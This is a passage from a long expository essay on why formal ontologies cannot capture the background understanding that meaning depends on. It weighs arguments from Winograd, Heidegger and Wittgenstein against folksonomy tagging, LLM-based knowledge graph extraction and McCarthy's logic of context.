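Suppose a doctor asks a nurse, "Is the patient eating?" If the doctor is about to examine her, the question is whether she is eating at this moment. If she is in hospital for anorexia, the doctor probably wants to know whether she has eaten some minimum amount in the past day. If she has just had surgery, the question may be whether she has eaten anything by mouth. The computer scientist Terry Winograd gave this example in *Thinking Machines* (1991), an essay later reprinted in Informatica's *Mind &lt;&gt; Computer* (1995). The nurse usually answers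 the right question without consciously choosing from a list of meanings.

A programmer might begin a rule in a medical program with "if Eating(x)" and write other rules for when Eating(x) holds. Unless everyone who writes or reads these rules understands "Eating" the same way, the program's results are unpredictable. The programmer can replace the term with two narrower ones, Currently-Dining and Taking-Solids, or add a rule that "Eating" means Currently-Dining in a context of immediate action. Either change handles the cases the programmer has thought of, but somebody still has to decide what counts as a context of immediate action, and a rule for deciding that would contain more terms to interpret.

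The general argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a statement, people draw on a background of practice, which consists of skills, purposes and habits that they share and seldom think about.
2. Nobody can list this background completely, because people have to interpret every rule for applying a category, and a further rule about how to interpret it would raise the same problem.
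3. A formal representation contains only what its authors have listed and what follows from it.
4. Therefore, a finite formal representation leaves out something that understanding requires.

Premise 1 comes mainly from the German philosophers Martin Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer, and premise 2 from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later work. Premise 3 is true of a formal ontology by definition. For example, the clinic's program could not describe Carla as a pharmacist until someone added a pharmacist class.

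### The background of practice

*Understanding Computers and Cognition* (Winograd and Flores, 1986) brought these philosophers to the attention of computer scientists. Winograd had written SHRDLU, a well-known program from around 1970 that obeyed typed commands about a simulated world of toy blocks. Fernando Flores had been a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. Winograd and Flores write in their preface that many of their intuitions about language did not fit their training in mathematics and computer science, and that they found themselves closer to writers on biology, hermeneutics and phenomenology (the philosophical description of experience).

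Heidegger held that people mostly deal with things by using them, and only sometimes by observing them and noting their properties. Someone hammering is exercising a skill, with other tools around them, for some purpose and usually in some social role, and need not have a description of any of this in mind. They start to think of the hammer as an object with a weight and a shape when they step back from the work, for example because the head has come loose. Heidegger thought this detached view depends on the practical one, and so cannot be the foundation for it.

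Gadamer made a similar point about reading and conversation. He used "prejudice" in its literal sense of a judgement made beforehand, and argued that nobody could understand anything without such judgements, because nothing would seem relevant or surprising. Prejudice only sometimes distorts interpretation. Winograd and Flores concluded that our implicit beliefs and assumptions "cannot all be made explicit".

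The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus had been drawing on Heidegger to criticize artificial intelligence since the 1960s. In *Making a Mind vs. Modeling the Brain* (1988), he and his brother Stuart suggested that common sense may consist of know-how, that is, knowing what to do in a vast number of special cases. A child who has played with liquids and solids for several years can handle them well. Researchers who try to state what the child knows end up with either rules that take more common sense to understand or formulas so complicated that they are unlikely to be in a child's mind. The brothers argued that everyday dealings with liquids and solids may have no theory behind them, even though physicists can write down laws of matter.

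Premise 1 is hard to deny. Lenat's examples of common sense support it, although he thought the background consisted of facts that people could write down. Heidegger's teacher Edmund Husserl had also treated the background as a very large system of beliefs. Lenat and the critics therefore agree that understanding needs a background, but disagree about whether anyone could list it.

### The regress of rules

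Husserl tried to describe everything that someone expects when they perceive an ordinary object. According to Dreyfus and Dreyfus, he spent twenty-five years on this and found that he had to include more and more of a person's understanding of the everyday world. At seventy-five, Husserl called phenomenology an "infinite task". In 1973, Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a similar structure for computers, the "frame", which represents a stereotyped situation such as a child's birthday party. A frame has fixed parts for what is always true of the situation, and slots with default values for what is usually true. Minsky acknowledged that building a knowledge base for frames was a major research problem, and the Dreyfus brothers saw this as a sign that he had taken on Husserl's task.

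Frames also raise a problem of relevance. Before a program can use its birthday frame, it has to recognise a birthday party and then decide which facts matter. A child who cries at the party may have lost a game, or may have a nut allergy, which would matter more than the party. Rules for choosing between frames would also apply only in some situations. Winograd wrote in 1984 that nobody had formalised the common-sense background that determines which of these structures are relevant and how they interact.

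Wittgenstein's early *Tractatus* described the world as a collection of independent atomic facts about simple objects, much like the 15 atomic facts about the clinic. Wittgenstein later gave this up, partly because he could not find the simple objects. He wrote that it makes no sense to speak absolutely of the simple parts of a chair. A carpenter might count legs, a seat and a back, and a chemist might count molecules, because the right division depends on the purpose of dividing it. Dreyfus and Dreyfus inferred that a programmer who looks for elements free of any purpose is removing the organisation that makes the elements useful.

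They thought this also prevents small domains from adding up to a large one. Physicists can model a simple system and then connect it to others, and researchers in the 1970s hoped to do the same with "micro-worlds" such as SHRDLU's blocks. But people can take part in business or the theatre only because they already understand everyday life, so these domains are not separate systems that combine to make it up. If this is right, Smith's argument that true descriptions must fit together is correct but incomplete, because consistent descriptions of many domains could still omit what people need in order to use any of them.

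The regress shows that no rule-follower can rely on written rules alone, which is less than critics sometimes suggest. If people needed a further rule each time they applied a rule, they could never apply one. Wittgenstein's answer was that people can follow a rule without interpreting it, because training and custom have taught them how to go on. Computers are similar in that a processor eventually carries out an instruction without looking up another instruction about how to do so. The regress therefore does not show that people have an ability that machines must lack.

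This is still a serious result for an ontology. Without further instructions, a reasoning program combines symbols according to the logic, whatever the symbols mean. The nurse's training, by contrast, includes years of seeing what doctors do with the answer. The axioms also leave out the naming, pointing and schooling that Kassel described.

### Blindness and gaps

In a passage quoted in the course notes *Creativity And Commitment*, Winograd and Flores write that someone who analyses a situation into objects and properties can then see only what the chosen terms can express. They called this "blindness" and regarded it as "necessary and inescapable", because nobody can reflect on anything without abstracting from it. They objected that a computer program is confined to the objects, properties and relations its programmer specified, whereas a person can notice the limits of a description and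 change it.

Winograd and Flores's example is DOCTOR, a 1960s program that imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in what the user typed. If someone typed "I am swallowing poison," it would ask how long they had been swallowing poison. Its patterns distinguished even fewer objects and properties than SHRDLU did, although it seemed to deal with all of human life. Winograd and Flores stressed that better deduction would not have helped. SHRDLU could reason about its blocks and had the same limitation. A theorem prover attached to DOCTOR could not have proved anything about poison, because the program's vocabulary did not include it.

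Winograd's 1991 essay distinguishes this blindness from gaps of anticipation, in which the vocabulary may be adequate but nobody wrote the necessary rule. The designer of a system for chemical spills may not have considered that rain could leak into the building or that a bottle could be mislabeled. CADUCEUS, a program for medical diagnosis, had 500 disease profiles, several thousand symptoms and 6,500 rules about how symptoms were related. After fifteen years of work, it gave the correct diagnosis in only 75% of carefully selected test cases, according to a report Winograd cites. The physician behind it believed that adding another 50 diseases would make it practical.

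A believer in explicit rules can reasonably answer that CADUCEUS was small by later standards and that its designers were improving it. Once an author finds a gap of this sort, filling it is a matter of effort. Blindness is harder to fix because the program cannot represent what it is missing. The two often look alike from outside, though, and some failures that critics attributed to the nature of representation may only have shown that the rules were incomplete.

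### Signs that lead to further signs

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) reached a similar regress through his theory of signs. He held that a sign stands for an object by producing an "interpretant", roughly the understanding it brings about in someone. The interpretant is itself a sign of the same object, so it can have its own interpretant. Someone might explain "patient" as "a person in a clinician's care", then "care" as "responsibility for someone's health", and so on without a natural end.

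In a formal ontology with n names, a chain of definitions that uses only those names must either stop or return to an earlier name within n steps. If it returns, the definitions are circular. If it stops, the last term has no definition, and its axioms can only restrict its use, as Gruber's axiom did for "connects". People who read the ontology's English documentation can continue the chain using everything else they know, but the reasoning program cannot.

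Peirce's theory does not by itself prove that interpretation is impossible to write down. A short rule can generate an endless series, as "add one" generates all the whole numbers. A critic also has to show that no finite rule produces the right interpretants, and this does not follow from there always being another one. In his later writings, Peirce also allowed the chain to end in a habit, a settled readiness to act in certain ways. This brings him close to Heidegger and Wittgenstein, who also thought that explanations come to an end and people then rely on practice.

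The Italian semiotician Umberto Eco applied Peirce's idea to dictionaries in *Semiotics and the Philosophy of Language* (1984). An ideal dictionary would define each word by a few fixed features drawn from a limited stock. An encyclopedia, in Eco's sense, contains whatever a culture knows or believes about what the word refers to. For "horse", the dictionary might list "animal" and a few distinguishing features, while the encyclopedia would include cavalry, racing, Pegasus and the price of hay. No one could complete such an encyclopedia, and parts of it would contradict each other.

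Eco argued that every dictionary of this kind is really a piece of an encyclopedia. His main evidence was the Tree of Porphyry, the ancestor of today's class hierarchies. The tree defines a human being as a rational, mortal animal. "Animal" has a place in the tree, but "rational" and "mortal" are differences that divide one class from another, and the tree does not define them. To explain them, its author needs general knowledge about thinking and dying that the tree does not contain. The same difference can also appear on more than one branch. Eco argued that these problems turn the tree into an open network of properties. He still thought dictionaries were useful as local, temporary arrangements of part of the encyclopedia, suited to a particular context.

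In *Keeping the Design Open*, a chapter in a guide to knowledge representation based on Peirce's philosophy, Bergman (2018) argues that knowledge systems should be designed to change, since continental drift and the bacterial cause of most stomach ulcers were once minority views. He recommends the open-world assumption because it lets people add information and extend the schema without rebuilding what is already there. He contrasts this with traditional databases, whose owners must agree on a single schema before storing anything.

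Someone who replies this way accepts all three premises but denies that the conclusion matters much in practice. That is reasonable when new kinds of case arrive slowly and a mistake in the meantime does little harm. But people still have to notice each new kind and extend the vocabulary. They would be too late for the doctor's question, because the nurse has to answer before the next release of the ontology.

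### Finite minds and explicit lists

An obvious objection is that people are finite too. A brain has a limited number of cells, and a nurse has had a limited number of experiences, yet nurses understand the question. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, mocked this side of the debate in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accusing humanities departments of hiring phenomenologists to assure them that a computer's finite number of states prevents it from engaging in "uniquely human" activities.

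Papert was right that finiteness is not the obstacle, because a finite device can respond to an unlimited number of situations, just as a short grammar generates an unlimited number of sentences. The critics can accept this. Winograd agreed that if brains are physical machines, then machines can be intelligent. He was sceptical only of "physical symbol systems", which apply rules to symbols that represent the world. When faced with the similar objection that common sense must be a solvable problem since people have solved it, the Dreyfus brothers replied that people may not have solved it by using knowledge at all. The word "finite" in the conclusion is therefore misleading, because the argument is about explicit representation, in which authors choose the terms and write the rules.

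Minsky, in *Why People Think Computers Can't*, rejected the inference from "we can't explain it now" to "no one ever could". He was discussing creativity, but the objection also applies to premise 2. Much of the support for that premise comes from past failures, from Husserl to the frames of the 1970s, and later attempts could succeed. Lenat's Cyc project relied on that possibility. Winograd quotes an early plan to encode about 400 articles from a desk encyclopedia and then hire people to add "the last 99 percent" of the world's knowledge. The regress of rules does not depend on the historical record, but it shows only that a list cannot determine its own application. The results of large projects still matter because the regress does not settle how much of the background a long enough list could capture.

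Machine learning challenges premise 3, since a program that learns may contain more than its programmers listed. Winograd and Flores considered this objection and were not persuaded. They argued that programs that learned by adjusting numerical weights did so within a structure a programmer had chosen, and that programs that formed new concepts built them by combining the concepts they had started with. Simulated evolution was in principle free of both restrictions, but they thought it had to search too many possibilities to learn anything significant.

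Two years later, the Dreyfus brothers were more hopeful about neural networks. Geoffrey Hinton had trained a network on family relationships without giving it features such as generation or nationality. Some of its units came to correspond roughly to such features, but most had no meaning that anyone could name. Dreyfus and Dreyfus took this as a sign that a system might act intelligently without a theory of its domain. Their worry was now about which cases a network would treat as similar. Any set of examples can be continued in many ways, and they suspected that a network would have to share human needs, emotions and something like a human body to continue them as people do. This now seems too strong, because language models have none of these and can usually tell which question the doctor is asking. Their success counts against the claim about bodies, but not against the claim about lists,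 since nobody gave these models a list of what "eating" can mean.

The premises are also weaker in some domains than in others. Chess players need very little background to decide which moves are legal. Someone who finds a brilliant move while the house is burning down may lack good sense, as the computer scientist Anatol Holt observed, but the move is still legal and brilliant. Winograd agreed that rule-based systems do well in stable, technical areas with few exceptions, and compared them to bureaucracies, which are fast and predictable for the same reason that they are bad at unusual cases. In such areas, premise 1 is close to false for the statements that the program handles, because people have already done the interpreting by agreeing on the rules of chess or on what goes in each box of a form.

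The argument does not rule out explicit representations used by people who can interpret them. A map omits nearly everything about a town, but visitors can find their way with it because they know what streets are. Similarly, if a program only flags a record for a receptionist, she can supply the background it lacks, but no one does so if the program refuses treatment or sends a bill on its own. The argument therefore counts against representation used alone, so designers have reason to ask who will interpret the result. Winograd and Flores had reached much the same conclusion and had gone on to design a system in which people communicated through a few fixed categories.

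### The dispute over The Coordinator

*A Language/Action Perspective on the Design of Cooperative Work* (Winograd, 1987) describes The Coordinator as a communication tool. It was based on the theory of speech acts, which the philosophers J. L. Austin and John Searle had developed from the observation that people do things by speaking. For example, an employer can give someone a job by saying "You're hired." To send a message through The Coordinator, a user chose from a short list of acts, such as a request or a promise, wrote the content in ordinary English and entered any dates. The program then kept track of who had promised what to whom. It left the interpretation of messages to the people who wrote them, which avoided the problem on which earlier programs had failed.

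In *Do Categories Have Politics?* (1993), Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, argued that this solution had a drawback for those people. She first questioned whether anyone's intention is clear enough to label in advance. Studies of recorded conversation had found that a speaker's meaning takes shape partly through the listener's reactions. For example, "Could you look at this?" may become a request or a casual remark depending on what the other person does next. The Coordinator made its users decide which they meant before they started typing.

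Suchman's larger objection was that categories can be instruments of control. She took an example from the sociologist Harvey Sacks's study of American teenagers and their cars. Adults had assigned these young people to the category "teenager". By calling themselves "hotrodders", they made their own category and decided who belonged to it and how members should behave. Suchman argued that office workers, similarly, already had elaborate ways of describing what they said to each other. The Coordinator replaced these with a scheme from outside and kept a record that others could use to hold the workers to account. Its designers presented the scheme as universal and as a remedy for the confusion of office life.

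Winograd (1994), in *Categories, Disciplines, and Social Coordination*, replied with the story of his grandfather's shop. At first his grandfather paid suppliers out of his pocket and put customers' money back into it. This worked while he had one or two employees, but as the business grew, he and the tax authorities needed written records. A firm with 10,000 employees and thousands of suppliers could not operate if each office invented its own bookkeeping, because nobody could match their accounts. Standard categories make new forms of cooperation possible. Winograd thought records of requests and promises did for work what records of payments did for money.

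He also denied that he had offered a complete theory of conversation. He wrote that no systematic account can fully capture mental life or social interaction, and that it would be "a dangerous form of blindness" to believe that one had. A choreographer can write down a dance in formal notation without supposing that the notation captures everything in it. Winograd conceded that explicit categories suit some work better than others, and reported that they had worked much better for managing engineering changes at a large manufacturer than among researchers in a telecommunications laboratory. He agreed that designers need the participation of the people whose work they describe.

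In *Speech Acts and Voices*, Suchman (1995) accepted that general categories can be useful, but asked who defines them and whose purposes they serve. She did not think that "effective coordination" had a single neutral meaning, because the members of an organisation have different and sometimes conflicting interests. The Coordinator reflected a manager's view of what was wrong with office communication. That was not wrong in itself, but presenting it as everyone's view hid other concerns. Suchman returned to the hermeneutic point in a footnote, writing that the categories depend on particular acts of interpretation that the theory does not explain.

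Neither Winograd nor Suchman had strong evidence about what happened in offices. Winograd relied on his own experience with the product and its successors, and Suchman acknowledged that she had analysed the designers' writings and had not studied people using it. She did cite field reports that users took up some of its features and ignored others as it suited them. She thought any success it had might therefore owe more to its adaptability than to the theory behind it. Winograd could accept much of this, since he also expected people to reinterpret whatever they find around them. Both thought that the categories work only because people interpret them, but they disagreed about how much freedom users should have to do so.

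The comparison with bookkeeping also supports Winograd less than it first appears. A payment of fifty dollars is the same amount whoever records it, even if accountants argue about its category. But a promise can be firm, reluctant or merely polite, and the Coordinator would record all three simply as promises. That is useful to a manager in another city who has never met the speaker, though colleagues who know the speaker can often tell the three apart, and for them the record leaves out that difference.

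### Work that a classification hides

Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied such losses in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), a book about classifications of diseases, races and work. They argued that every classification makes some things visible and others invisible, and that people who use one for long enough stop noticing that anyone chose it. One of their cases is the Nursing Interventions Classification, which nursing researchers at the University of Iowa developed. This long list of what nurses do gives each item a name, a definition and a set of typical activities.

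The researchers began the list because hospitals' records contained a great deal about doctors' decisions and little about nurses' work. Work without a category is hard to count, so administrators can easily cut it and scholars can hardly study it. The list includes technical procedures as well as items such as spiritual support and the use of humour to build a relationship with a patient. It therefore brought into the record some of the skilled practice that Heidegger's followers say people overlook.

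Bowker and Star found that this visibility had drawbacks. Once a hospital can count an activity, it can also time it, compare nurses by it or assign it to cheaper staff. Hospitals can also compare entries only if they are uniform, but a joke that comforts one patient may offend another. Winograd had similarly warned that if doctors' pay or promotion depends on a program that evaluates them, they will gradually adapt their practice to what it can represent. The nurse who answered the doctor's question correctly would get no credit for understanding it unless someone added a category for that. Even then, the record would show only that she had understood it, and the next nurse could not learn from the entry how to do the same.

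## The case for letting categories come from use

The Iowa researchers had to agree on a list of nursing activities before any hospital could use it to record work. In the early 2000s several websites did the reverse, letting people label things in whatever words they liked and leaving any categories to emerge from the labels. The best known was Delicious, a site for saving bookmarks. Someone who saved a web page there could tag it with words such as "software" or "funny", and everyone else could see the tags.

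In *Ontology is Overrated* (2005), Clay Shirky argued for letting categories come from use. He objected to designing categories in advance to cover every possible case, as library cataloguers do when they assume that books not yet written already have a place. Shirky quoted Gruber's definition of an ontology, but most of his examples were library classifications and web directories, which have no axioms, so some of his arguments apply much better than others to formal ontologies.

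### Shelves, mind reading and fortune telling

The Library of Congress puts the Balkan Peninsula at the same level of its history classification as Asia and Africa. This is odd as geography, but Shirky pointed out that the scheme is meant to help people find books on shelves, and the library has a lot of books about the Balkans. A book can cover several subjects but can sit in only one place on the shelves, so a cataloguer must choose a main subject.

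A web page can be listed in any number of places, but Yahoo, whose staff sorted pages into a hierarchy, allowed each page at most three. Visitors who looked for Books and Literature under Entertainment found only a pointer to its "real" place under Humanities. Shirky argued that with enough links nobody needs the hierarchy. No cataloguer would create a category for pages that contain both "obstreperous" and "Minnesota", but Google could assemble one when somebody searched for both words.

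This argument is strong against Yahoo's directory but weak against formal ontologies, which never required each item to have a single place. In OWL, for example, an individual can belong to any number of classes unless an axiom forbids it.

Shirky's other two arguments do apply to ontologies. He wrote that cataloguers have to read minds. If some people tag a page "movies", others "film" and others "cinema", a cataloguer will want to merge the three words. LiveJournal, a blogging site, let its users list their interests in free text and did not merge similar terms. Shirky thought this was right, because the choice of word shows what kind of person is speaking, and people who say "cinema" often don't want to meet people who say "movies". More is lost by merging "queer" and "homosexual", since people who talk about "queer politics" and people who talk about "the homosexual agenda" rarely share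 political views.

Cataloguers also have to predict the future. A book about Dresden will always be about Dresden, but whoever filed it under East Germany assumed that the country would last. When the Soviet Union broke up, the Library of Congress renamed the class "Former Soviet Union" because it did not have the staff to reshelve the books. An ontology can handle such changes better than a shelf can, for example by recording that Dresden was in East Germany from 1949 to 1990. But its author must have allowed for dates, and someone who thought the country was permanent might not have, just as the author of the clinic's axioms did not consider that doctors get sick.

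Shirky granted that fixed categories work well in some places. They work better when the domain is small and stable, with formal categories, clear edges and a limited range of things to classify. Expert cataloguers, expert users who coordinate with each other, and an authority who can settle disputes also help. The periodic table is close to the ideal domain because it has only a hundred or so elements, each with a definite number of protons. Even there, "noble gas" is a slightly odd name for a group that includes helium, which is a liquid when cold enough. DSM-IV, the manual of mental disorders that American psychiatrists then used, depended more on experts and authority. The American Psychiatric Association decided which symptoms made up a disorder, and trained psychiatrists applied its decisions. The web had almost none of these advantages. A hospital has some, since it employs experts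 and can issue rules, but the edges of a category such as "patient" are often unclear.

### What people did with tags

Shirky predicted that tagging would get better as more people did it. An eccentric tag does no harm once others have tagged the same page, and a searcher needs only one other person who describes the page the same way. But thousands of people tagging without a shared list could also have produced chaos.

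Golder and Huberman studied tagging on Delicious in *The Structure of Collaborative Tagging Systems*. In June 2005 they collected the complete histories of 212 popular pages (19,422 bookmarks) and 229 users (68,668 bookmarks). Users' habits varied a great deal, and some tags, such as "toread" and "mystuff", were meant only for the users themselves. Yet after a page had received about 100 bookmarks, each tag's share of all the tags on that page barely changed.

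To explain this, Golder and Huberman described an urn with one red and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this many times. The proportion of red balls settles, but if the person starts again, it will settle at a different value, and every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If Delicious users were just copying the tags they saw, the vocabulary for a page could depend on who happened to tag it first. Golder and Huberman doubted that copying explained everything, because Delicious displayed only the most common tags for a page, yet the shares of rarer tags also settled.

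Stable tag shares are weaker evidence of agreement than they look. Once a page has 1,000 tags, another one can change a share by at most about a tenth of a percentage point, so the shares would settle even if everyone chose tags at random. *Semantic Stability in Social Tagging Streams* (Wagner, Strohmaier and colleagues, 2013), which Huberman co-wrote, made this criticism and proposed a stricter test. The test compares the ranking of a page's tags before and after new ones arrive, giving most weight to the top ten. A score of 1 means that the ranking is unchanged, and random tagging mostly scored below 0.2. On Twitter, people sorted accounts into named lists, usually without seeing what names others had chosen. After 1,000 such labels, 90% of the heavily labelled accounts scored above 0.5. Rankings settled faster and more firmly on Delicious and the book-cataloguing site LibraryThing, where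 people could easily copy each other's tags. So people agreed even when they mostly couldn't see each other's choices, and copying increased the agreement.

In *The Role of Tag Suggestions in Folksonomies*, Bollen and Halpin (2009) separated the effects of copying and shared knowledge more directly. They randomly assigned 300 people to tag 11 websites, showing them either seven suggested tags for each site or none, and 222 of them tagged at least one site. Among people who saw suggestions, the seven most common tags for a site included 81% of the suggested ones on average. Among people who saw none, the figure was still 52%.

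Bollen and Halpin held that earlier data of this kind undermined Shirky's assumption that users would not agree. This finding is a problem for Shirky because tags are useful to strangers only if people agree to some extent, but the more they agree, the easier it is for a cataloguer to guess their words in advance. Heymann and Garcia-Molina (2009), in *Contrasting Controlled Vocabulary and Tagging*, compared readers' tags for books with Library of Congress subject headings. They found that many of the words were the same or similar, but that people used them quite differently. This partly helps Shirky's case, because experts may be good at guessing which words people will use and still be wrong about what people will apply them to.

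The prediction about growth did not hold on Delicious. Chi and Mytkowicz (2008), in *Understanding the Efficiency of Social Tagging Systems Using Information Theory*, measured how efficiently the site's tags led people to documents. The Noisy Channel's *The Efficiency of Social Tagging* (2008) reports that they found efficiency falling over time and suspected the interface, which encouraged people to reuse popular tags. A tag already on a huge number of pages does little to narrow a search.

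Tagging let new categories appear without anyone's permission. Golder and Huberman mention a page on which the tag "ajax" suddenly became popular after programmers began using the word for a group of technologies that previously had no common name. But a new tag isn't added to old bookmarks automatically. One user in their data started using a certain tag at around the 2,500th bookmark, and would have had to go back through all the earlier ones to make the tag reliable for searching.

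### What tags cannot do

A search for "television" misses pages that people have tagged only "tv", and the searcher cannot know how many. Golder and Huberman considered this a significant problem for tagging. Words with several related senses cause the opposite problem, since a search for "window" returns pages about both holes in walls and panes of glass. People also prefer different levels of detail. A search for "africa" and "cats" misses an article tagged only "cheetah", whereas a program with the axiom that every cheetah is a cat could at least find it under "cats".

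*On Overrated Ontologies* (2005), an early reply to Shirky on the Harvard blog The Longest Now, describes a hypothetical search for "Georgias" that would return the American state, the country, the woman's name and the Greek sophist Gorgias in separate sections. For this to work, someone must already have told the four apart. The blogger wanted classifications that learn from how people tag but are "not dictated" by it.

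Shirky wrote of tags that "the semantics here are in the users, not in the system", and he did not claim that they would help computers understand anything. Delicious could suggest "OSX" to someone who had typed "Mac", because many people used both tags, but it had no record that OSX is an operating system. That is good enough for search, where a person looks at the results and ignores the bad ones, but not for a program that has to draw conclusions. If the clinic replaced its axioms with free tags, a sick doctor would no longer cause a contradiction, but the program could no longer infer anyone's role from who treats whom.

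Gruber (2005), in *Ontology of Folksonomy*, agreed with what Shirky wrote about rigid hierarchies but thought he had missed the point of ontologies. Tagging sites needed a shared ontology to exchange data as much as anybody did. Suppose a travel site wants to display a user's photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, along with their tags. The two sites first have to agree on what a record of tagging contains. An object and a tag are not enough if people want to see only their colleagues' tags, so Gruber added the tagger. Once sites pool their records, they need to know where each came from, so he added the source. He also wanted users to be able to outvote spammers, which requires a way to reject a tag, and so arrived at a relation with five places:

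Tagging(object, tag, tagger, source, + or −)

People can use any word they like as a tag, but tagging comes with a few rules. For instance, applying the same tag to the same object twice counts as only one vote. Sites also have to make clear whether they treat "San Francisco" and "sanfrancisco" as one tag.

Shirky could accept most of this, since he also wanted every tag to carry the user's name and the time. Gruber's five places omit the time, which suggests that even a very small ontology can leave out something a likely user considers essential. The reply also does not solve the problems of mind reading and fortune telling for anyone who writes an ontology of patients or countries, because that person still has to guess how others will use the terms.

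### Extracting facts from text

The same choice arises in designing programs that turn text into knowledge graphs. Suppose the clinic's notes contain the sentences "Ana saw Ben", "Ana examined Ben" and "Ana taught Ben to inject insulin". A program with a fixed schema, meaning a list of permitted types and relations, might have to record each sentence as "treats" or leave it out. A schema-free program makes up a relation name for each sentence as it reads.

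*Data Overdose?* (2025), a study of biomedical text, points out that a fixed schema reduces false relations and makes the results easier to connect to existing databases, but cannot capture new kinds of relation. In *LLM-Guided Ontology-Driven Knowledge Graph Construction from Unstructured Text* (2026), describing the schema's permitted types to a language model improved its F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false extractions, by up to 36%. The quality of the graph still depended heavily on how much the schema covered.

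Schema-free extraction can keep whatever the text mentions, but in extreme cases it produces almost as many relation names as facts. Someone who asked the clinic's graph whom Ana had treated would then miss most of the answers. The usual remedy is to merge the names afterwards. *Few-shot Continual Relation Extraction via Open Information Extraction* (2025) summarizes a method that Zhang and Soh proposed in 2024, in which a language model extracts facts freely, defines each relation name it used, and merges names with similar meanings. This amounts to the thesaurus that Shirky distrusted, except that the program compiles it after reading the text. Merging can still lose information. If the program merges "saw" and "examined", the graph no longer shows which of Ana's visits included an examination.

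TRACE-KG, a recent system described in *Traceable Context-Enriched Knowledge Graph Generation with Induced Schemas* (Abolhasani, Ba and colleagues, 2026), is designed to avoid that loss. A language model first collects every mention of a thing, with a short description and the passage that supports it. The system groups similar mentions, and the model decides which of them refer to the same thing. An ordinary program checks each decision for errors of form before carrying it out. The system then sorts the things into classes, and the classes into broader groups. It extracts relations only after that, along with any conditions on them, such as that a relation holds only while a machine is in a certain mode. It gives similar relations a common name but keeps the original wording and the source passage, so a user can check whether the text used "saw" or "examined".

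Abolhasani and colleagues tested whether graphs made from articles still supported a list of facts from those articles. TRACE-KG's graphs supported 90% of the facts, compared with 56% and 64% for two systems that extract without a schema. AutoSchemaKG, which also forms its own schema, reached 95%, though much of what it stored stayed close to the source's wording. *AutoSchemaKG* (2025) reports that the system has produced graphs with more than 900 million nodes, which may contain contradictions.

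Baldwin and Ghanavati (2026), in *Knowledge Graph Representations for LLM-Based Policy Compliance Reasoning*, compared fixed and invented categories on the same task. Five language models each made graphs of three documents on AI risk, including the EU's AI Act, and used them to answer 42 questions. One graph had to use seven types of thing and six relations from an existing ontology, while the other used types the model invented. The invented types led to slightly better answers for three of the models and slightly worse ones for the other two. With the fixed schema, roughly half of everything was classed as "risk control", which is the kind of compression Shirky complained about. With invented types, one model produced 47, many of which it used only once, while a more capable model used 21. How well a program can do without a schema therefore seems to depend on how well the model itself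 groups similar things without a list, and the graphs from stronger models may need less tidying afterwards.

The main reason to have a fixed schema is to exchange data with other systems, but Baldwin and Ghanavati did not test whether either kind of graph could do this. Abolhasani and colleagues came closer to testing it. They ran TRACE-KG on sentences from 19 subject areas and compared its classes with human-made ontologies for the same areas, which the system had no access to. It had a compatible class for 98% of the human-made classes, weighted by how often they occurred, but an exact equivalent for only 50%. Most of the other compatible classes were narrower than the human-made ones. A search for a broad class could still work if someone recorded which narrower classes belong under it, but a program that treated the matched classes as identical would get about half of them wrong.

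## The case for many local ontologies that people keep revising

Two groups whose classes don't match can also keep their ontologies separate and write rules for translating statements from one to the other. People who favour this approach accept that any one ontology leaves something out, but they think knowledge as a whole can stay open because there can be many small ontologies, each fixed only until someone revises it, and people can always add another.

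### Truth in a context

John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, developed a logic of context at Stanford. According to *Context in Artificial Intelligence*, his main motive was what he called the problem of generality. People often have to redesign part of a program to make it handle one more possibility, even a seemingly minor one. For example, the medical program Mycin would have needed a context for the whole treatment to account for a patient's alarming dehydration in its prescriptions.

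In *Notes on Formalizing Context*, McCarthy (1993) made contexts into objects that a program can name and reason about. The basic formula, ist(c, p), means that the proposition p is true in the context c. "Holmes is a detective" is true in the context of the Sherlock Holmes stories, and "Holmes is a Supreme Court Justice" is true in the context of American legal history. Holmes has no wife in the stories and one in the legal history. The meaning of a relation can also change with context. "McCarthy is at Stanford" may mean in one context that he works there, and in another that he is on campus now.

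McCarthy declined to define "context". Some contexts are small enough to describe completely, but for a conversation, he wrote, "we cannot list all the common assumptions of the participants". Winograd and the Dreyfus brothers had argued something similar. McCarthy responded by stating a few useful facts about such a context and leaving the rest unstated.

A program can enter a context, reason there as if its statements were simply true, and leave with a conclusion of the form ist(c, q). To use that conclusion elsewhere, it needs a lifting rule, which relates what is true in one context to what is true in another. McCarthy's worked example concerns toy blocks. A small theory has two axioms: a block that is on another is above it, and if x is above y and y is above z, then x is above z. The theory doesn't mention time, which keeps it simple, but a robot that moves blocks has to know what is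 above what in a particular situation. McCarthy therefore gave each situation its own context and wrote three lifting rules. By one, x is on y in situation s exactly when "x is on y" is true in the context for s. Another does the same for "above", and the third makes the small theory true in every such context. If block A is on block B in situation S0, the program can reason as follows:

1. "A is on B" is true in the context for S0, by the lifting rule for "on".
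2. The small theory holds in that context, so on entering it the program can conclude that A is above B.
3. On leaving, the program uses the lifting rule for "above" to conclude that A is above B in situation S0.

Whoever wrote the two axioms didn't have to know that a robot would later use them.

Lifting rules can also connect databases. McCarthy imagined that General Electric and the US Air Force both record prices for the same jet engines, but make different assumptions about spare parts and warranties. If one listed an engine at $5 million and the other listed it at $5.6 million with spare parts, a program that compared the figures directly would report an error. McCarthy proposed a third context whose vocabulary can express what a price includes, with rules for translating both databases into it. As with Smith's translators, this takes fewer sets of rules than connecting every pair of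 databases. But the third context is a small shared ontology, and the people who write it have to agree on what counts as a spare part.

A narrow context also reduces the work of reasoning. In a well-known puzzle, three missionaries and three cannibals must cross a river in a small boat without the cannibals ever outnumbering the missionaries on either bank. Understanding the puzzle takes a good deal of common sense, but solving it requires tracking only the number of missionaries and cannibals on each bank and the position of the boat. McCarthy (1996), in *A Logical AI Approach to Context*, pointed out that this leaves 32 states (four possible numbers of missionaries on one bank, times four of cannibals, times two boat positions). A program can search these quickly and still has the rest of its knowledge for other problems.

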